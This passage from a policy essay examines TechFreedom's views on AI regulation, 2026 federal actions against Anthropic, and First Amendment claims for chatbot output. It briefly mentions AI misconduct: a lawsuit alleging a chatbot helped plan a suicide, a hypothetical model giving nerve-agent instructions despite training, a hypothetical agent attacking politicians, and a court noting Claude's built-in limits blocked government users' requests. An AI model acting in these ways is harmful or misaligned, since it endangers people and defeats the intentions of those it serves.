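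Testing before release could prevent the attack instead. A developer can hire biologists to ask the model for dangerous help and compare their results with what people achieve using a search engine. If the model makes a large difference, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release. Such tests can miss dangers, and false alarms delay useful products, including medical ones. But TechFreedom's own advice gives a reason to test. In TechFreedom's *AI Action Plan Should Uphold Free Speech, Promote Open-Source Models*, Jung asked federal agencies to judge open models by the risks and benefits they add beyond those of closed models and other technologies. Agencies can hardly do that unless someone tests the models, and once an open model is released, it is too late to act on a bad result.

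Regulating late can also fail for less dramatic harms. In AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, Amba Kak argued against the moratorium, saying social media had shown that it is almost impossible to "play catch up" once harmful business models have taken hold. According to notes on the debate *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks that learning from mistakes stops working once a mistake can be fatal. Liability has the same weakness for catastrophes, because damages that can replace lost income cannot bring back the dead, and nobody would be left to receive them after an extinction.

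How much to spend on preventing such harms still depends on p(doom), which is disputed. The point could also support either a few weeks of testing or the ban on superintelligence that Tegmark wants, so it does not settle which precaution to take.

### Szóka and existing law

Szóka has written little about laws against catastrophic AI risk. His fullest treatment of AI law appears to be *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Sayyed and Jung, 2025), a submission to the Department of Justice about consumer protection and competition that does not discuss catastrophes.

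Szóka and colleagues want Congress to stop states from applying their own consumer protection laws to AI, and to let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer law instead. An attorney general would have to give the FTC 30 days' notice before suing, and the FTC could take over the case. Private citizens could not sue under this scheme. States could not seek fines over novel practices, because the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" conduct is too vague to give companies fair warning. Courts might still order companies to compensate consumers. Szóka and colleagues also argue that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect generative AI from consumer protection claims, because the AI helps create the content.

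These proposals fit awkwardly with regulating outcomes. That approach leaves companies free to experiment but holds them responsible for the harm they do, so the consequences have to be serious enough to influence them. Under these proposals, a company whose novel product harmed people would often face little more than an order to stop. According to one passage, Congress should even "preempt the application of state laws to AI services", at least for those in nationwide use. The context suggests this means consumer protection law, but taken literally it would also cover the state negligence law under which victims of an AI-assisted attack would sue. The plan also gives the FTC a central role, only months after Barthold accused the Trump administration of using tech regulation to punish its enemies.

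TechFreedom also lists an *Orange County Register* article of 1 April 2024, "'Unregulated AI' is a myth", but doesn't name its author, who may not be Szóka. The title matches TechFreedom's official position, which Jung set out in 2025. He argued that existing laws "already address most policy concerns related to AI" and that agencies should enforce them instead of writing new ones. That is a fair description of the law on fraud or discrimination, but no general federal law required developers to check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone build a weapon.

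### The federal measures of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration itself wanted to examine models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days beforehand. National security agencies lead a classified testing process that determines which models qualify, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, a clause that Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls its most important. Kristian Stout welcomed the voluntary approach in the International Center for Law and Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned that the reviews could still become a gatekeeping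 system that favours established companies.

Ten days later the government used export controls to restrict two models already on the market. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The government did not publish the order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Foreign Policy In Focus, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*,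 2026).

Critics with quite different politics thought the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, described it as a de facto licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it "voluntary" in name only.

TechFreedom does not appear to have commented publicly on the executive order or the withdrawal of the two models, though it had backed Anthropic in a different dispute with the government that April. The episode resembles what Szóka has long warned about, with officials using broad powers against a company on grounds that outsiders could not examine. But those powers came from export controls, not an AI safety statute, and Congress had not defined what makes a model too dangerous to release or what its developer must do about it.

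Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law to fill that gap. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal to let the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but only for four specified kinds of risk. Such a law would still leave officials some discretion, which a hostile administration could abuse. But it would give a company published criteria to hold the government to, which Anthropic did not have in June.

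## The claim that the First Amendment protects AI

Szóka, Jung and Barthold argue that many AI laws are unwise. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper TechFreedom published that March, argues that the Constitution forbids many AI laws, whether or not they are wise. If a chatbot's output counts as speech, a legislature needs a much stronger reason to control it than to regulate cars or medicines.

### The election debate

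TechFreedom has made a free speech case for AI since at least September 2023, when it testified to the Senate on AI and elections. In January 2024, episode 363 of the podcast discussed fears of an "infocalypse", in which convincing fakes would leave voters unable to tell what was true. That September the group filed comments on an FCC proposal about AI-generated content in political advertising, according to TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*. The title of a TechFreedom article from the same debate, "A.I. Panic is Causing First Amendment Hallucinations", suggests that fear was making people imagine gaps in free speech law. The law does protect many false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court sided with a man who had lied about winning a military honour, so a legislature cannot ban a political fake merely because it is untrue.

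AI fakes had less effect on the 2024 elections than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton critics of p(doom) figures, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, collected by journalists at *Wired*. Half had no deceptive purpose, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The sample leaves out anything the journalists missed, and the tools are much better now. Still, it supports TechFreedom's complaint that legislators were reacting to predicted harm.

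In his paper, Barthold focuses on the conversation between a person and a chatbot. He leaves deepfake laws aside because they concern what people do with AI outputs afterwards.

### Whose speech it is

Barthold compares chatbots to printing presses and film cameras, which have no rights of their own, although the people who use them do. Someone who has a chatbot draft a petition is clearly speaking. It is less clear who is speaking when she asks it a question and reads the answer, and there Barthold relies on the rights of readers and developers.

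Barthold argues mainly from the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that the Post Office could not make an American return a postcard before it would deliver his copy of *Peking Review*, a Chinese communist magazine. In 1959 the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read. Barthold concludes that Americans have a right to read what a chatbot writes, and that the government can't get around this right by pressuring the company that runs the chatbot.

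But all the cases he lists involved human authors or speakers. Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak, which would leave nothing to complete if nobody is speaking. He replies that in other opinions the Court has valued access to information for its own sake, and that a text's power lies in its effect on the reader. Legal scholars had made similar arguments before him. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski's *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* found a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of First Amendment doctrine. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) is more cautious. It says that AI is not human but that restrictions on it might raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human speakers or listeners.

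Barthold bases his argument about developers on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. A majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a company expresses itself when it decides which posts to show, rank or remove. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts on other grounds, so this reasoning wasn't strictly necessary to the result, as Barthold acknowledges. He argues that an AI company makes the same kind of choice when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and decides what the model should refuse to do.

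Barthold's main example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. He wrote about it at the time in a *City Journal* essay, "Startlingly New". He argues that people were angry with Google because they understood that Gemini was expressing opinions Google controlled, and that Google soon changed Gemini. But people also blame carmakers for bad brakes, which aren't speech. The example works only because pictures are already a form of expression.

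### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but also wrote a concurrence. In it, she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. Barthold devoted episode 431 of the Tech Policy Podcast, *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, to this opinion, which he calls "oddly popular, wholly wrong". He complains that she was only asking questions, but several lower courts have treated them as answers.

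Barthold thinks courts should not try to measure human choice. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves. An editor might run an article on a gut feeling, as a favour to a friend or after tossing a coin. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade could exclude a gay group even though they let almost everyone else march. Barthold reads the decision to mean that they would have had the same protection if they had let everyone in. He thinks expression is protected as long as a person made some choice in the process and the end product is expressive.

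He is right that judges would struggle to say how much choice is enough. But his own rule is very broad, since every machine involved a choice by someone. Salib (2024), the leading scholarly opponent of this view, argues that developers design chatbots to produce almost any message, including many that no developer has thought of or would endorse. In his view, a chatbot's answers are no more its developer's speech than a child's words are her parents'.

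Salib's objection is strongest when a model does something its developer trained it not to do. If a company tries and fails to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, it has not made an editorial choice to publish the instructions. The only remaining basis for protecting that output is the reader's right to receive information. Safety advocates worry most about outputs of this kind.

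Barthold concedes that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might become so remote from human input that nobody's editorial rights apply, though he would still claim a right to read what the agents write to one another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a man who tells an AI agent to bring down every politician who wants to regulate AI, and leaves it to choose the targets, the words and the places to publish. It asks whether courts could borrow from copyright law, which has already had to decide how much a person must contribute to a machine's work.

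### The Character.AI suit and the critics

The first court to consider the question did not accept Barthold's view. A teenage boy had exchanged messages with a Character.AI chatbot playing a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and he killed himself after a last conversation with it. His mother sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on that ground, citing Barrett's opinion. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

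Conway left open whether AI output is speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that it was at such an early stage, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), and the parties settled before she had to decide. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected. Other families have since brought similar suits and met the same defence. One suit, recounted in the podcast episode *The Post-Human First Amendment*, alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam Raine plan his suicide.

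Barthold discussed lawsuits of this type in episode 418. In the paper he argues that the First Amendment forbids them because they blame a company for the message its chatbot conveyed. He says that calling the chatbot a defective product makes no difference, since a book is a product too ("When a book binding explodes, call me"). But he writes that AI companies should work tirelessly to prevent such deaths, and he allows that a family might overcome a First Amendment defense by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide. The allegations in the Raine case seem to fit that exception.

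Conservatives have also attacked this position. The podcast episode about Raine shares its title with an essay by John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn in the Winter 2026 issue of *National Affairs*. They argue that the founders understood free speech as a natural right of human beings, and that modern courts were wrong to extend it to corporations. In *The First Amendment as Suicide Pact*, Littlejohn imagines Tesla's lawyers resisting rules on self-driving cars by arguing that the rules restrain an algorithm's "speech".

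Barthold answers the Tesla example well by pointing out that a chatbot's purpose is to talk, while a car's is to drive. He also points out that if corporations had no speech rights, the government could bully Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. He asks both parties to imagine their opponents in charge. A president who controlled AI outputs could require every chatbot to agree that the 2020 election was stolen, or to refuse to discuss Gaza. The fear is reasonable and fits TechFreedom's long-standing distrust of official discretion, but it supports strict limits on political control of chatbots much better than protection for everything a chatbot produces.

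Some opponents think Barthold may well be right about current law. Salib reports that Lawrence Lessig expects that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine would protect AI outputs, and that Lessig takes this as a reason to rethink the doctrine. Barthold has also made his case to a mixed audience on a panel at the State of the Net conference, which became episode 432 of the Tech Policy Podcast, *The New Frontiers of Speech*.

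### Which safety rules the argument reaches

Even if AI outputs are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them, and Barthold describes three tests. A prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, is almost always unconstitutional. A law that singles out particular content, viewpoints or speakers must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that compels speech faces an easier test if it requires only factual, uncontroversial information and isn't too burdensome. Barthold would limit that easier test to commercial transactions and the prevention of deception.

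The First Amendment argument applies most directly to limits on outputs. Barthold thinks a New York bill to stop chatbots from giving substantive legal or medical advice would fail strict scrutiny, since it could cover a chatbot that only explained a statute. However, he thinks a duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line could conceivably pass. If preventing a suicide is a compelling interest, so is preventing a massacre, and a narrow ban on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent should have a fair chance in court, though a ban on discussing dangerous biology would not.

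**Required disclosures** are a harder case. Barthold objects to a Florida bill that would have made companion chatbots remind children every hour that they are not human. He is also uneasy about a Utah law that exposes companies offering therapy-like chatbots to liability unless they keep a detailed safety policy and records of how they trained the model. A developer could use the same reasoning to challenge SB 53's requirement that companies publish safety plans. But Barthold accepts most securities disclosures because they report facts in a commercial setting, and a safety incident report is quite similar. A published risk assessment is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it contains opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made websites report on how their content might harm children.

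**Testing before release** does not by itself restrict what a model can produce. If a company must measure how much its model helps an amateur make a pathogen but can still release it, the First Amendment objection is fairly weak. The objection is much stronger if officials can block the release, as they could under Amodei's proposal, because that looks like a prior restraint. The government would reply that it is judging a dangerous capability, not an idea. But a chatbot's capability consists of producing text, so a court would have to decide whether that distinction holds.

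Security duties are largely safe from First Amendment challenges. Barthold says the state may regulate a chatbot's "data practices, cybersecurity, energy usage, whatever", which would cover a duty to stop thieves from copying a frontier model. Rules on what AI agents do should be fairly safe too, since emptying a bank account is not speech just because a language model initiated it. The fear of losing control of AI is mainly about systems that act, and an argument about reading and writing does little to shield those systems from regulation.

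Barthold considers superhuman AI that wants to manipulate or harm people, but only in a footnote, where he calls it "such a speculative concern, it's hard to know what to do with it". He compares acting on the concern to stripping newspapers of their rights in case a Bond villain secretly buys them all, and adds that a more powerful government would be more useful to a hostile AI. Yet elsewhere in the paper he says fear of AI "is not baseless". The newspaper comparison fits an AI that persuades people, but not one that breaks into computers or runs a laboratory. His point about government power is better, although it is a stronger argument against government control of AI than against mandatory testing.

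The argument is also hard to reconcile with TechFreedom's preference for punishing harm over supervising development. Barthold rejects a general "duty of care" for AI companies because he regards it as a duty to censor when the product is speech. If a killer used a chatbot's instructions to make a pathogen, the victims' families would be suing over text. Unless courts read Barthold's exception for active facilitation broadly, the developer could escape both the safety rule and the lawsuit.

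### Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026 the First Amendment helped Anthropic, a company that supports safety rules, in a dispute with the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to remove them. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued.

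TechFreedom's notes for episode 433, in which its staff sided with Anthropic, don't give their reasons, but Barthold's paper suggests one: if a company's safeguards are editorial choices, the government may not punish it for keeping them. The libertarian Cato Institute, which joined a brief supporting Anthropic, made this argument explicitly in *Pentagon's Retaliation Against Anthropic Threatens Free Speech*. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) thought the company could also have relied on *303 Creative*, the case of a web designer who did not want to make sites for gay weddings. Anthropic mainly made the simpler argument that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

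Judge Rita Lin accepted that argument on 27 August in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), pointing to an official memo that complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short stay.

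Her ruling offers little support for Barthold's theory, because it protects what Amodei said, not what Claude writes. She also found that the disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department, so they are hard to describe as editorial choices built into a model.

A month later Anthropic lost a parallel case over a designation under a different law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The decision left in force a label that bars the military and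 its contractors from using Claude.

Anthropic petitioned against the decision on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
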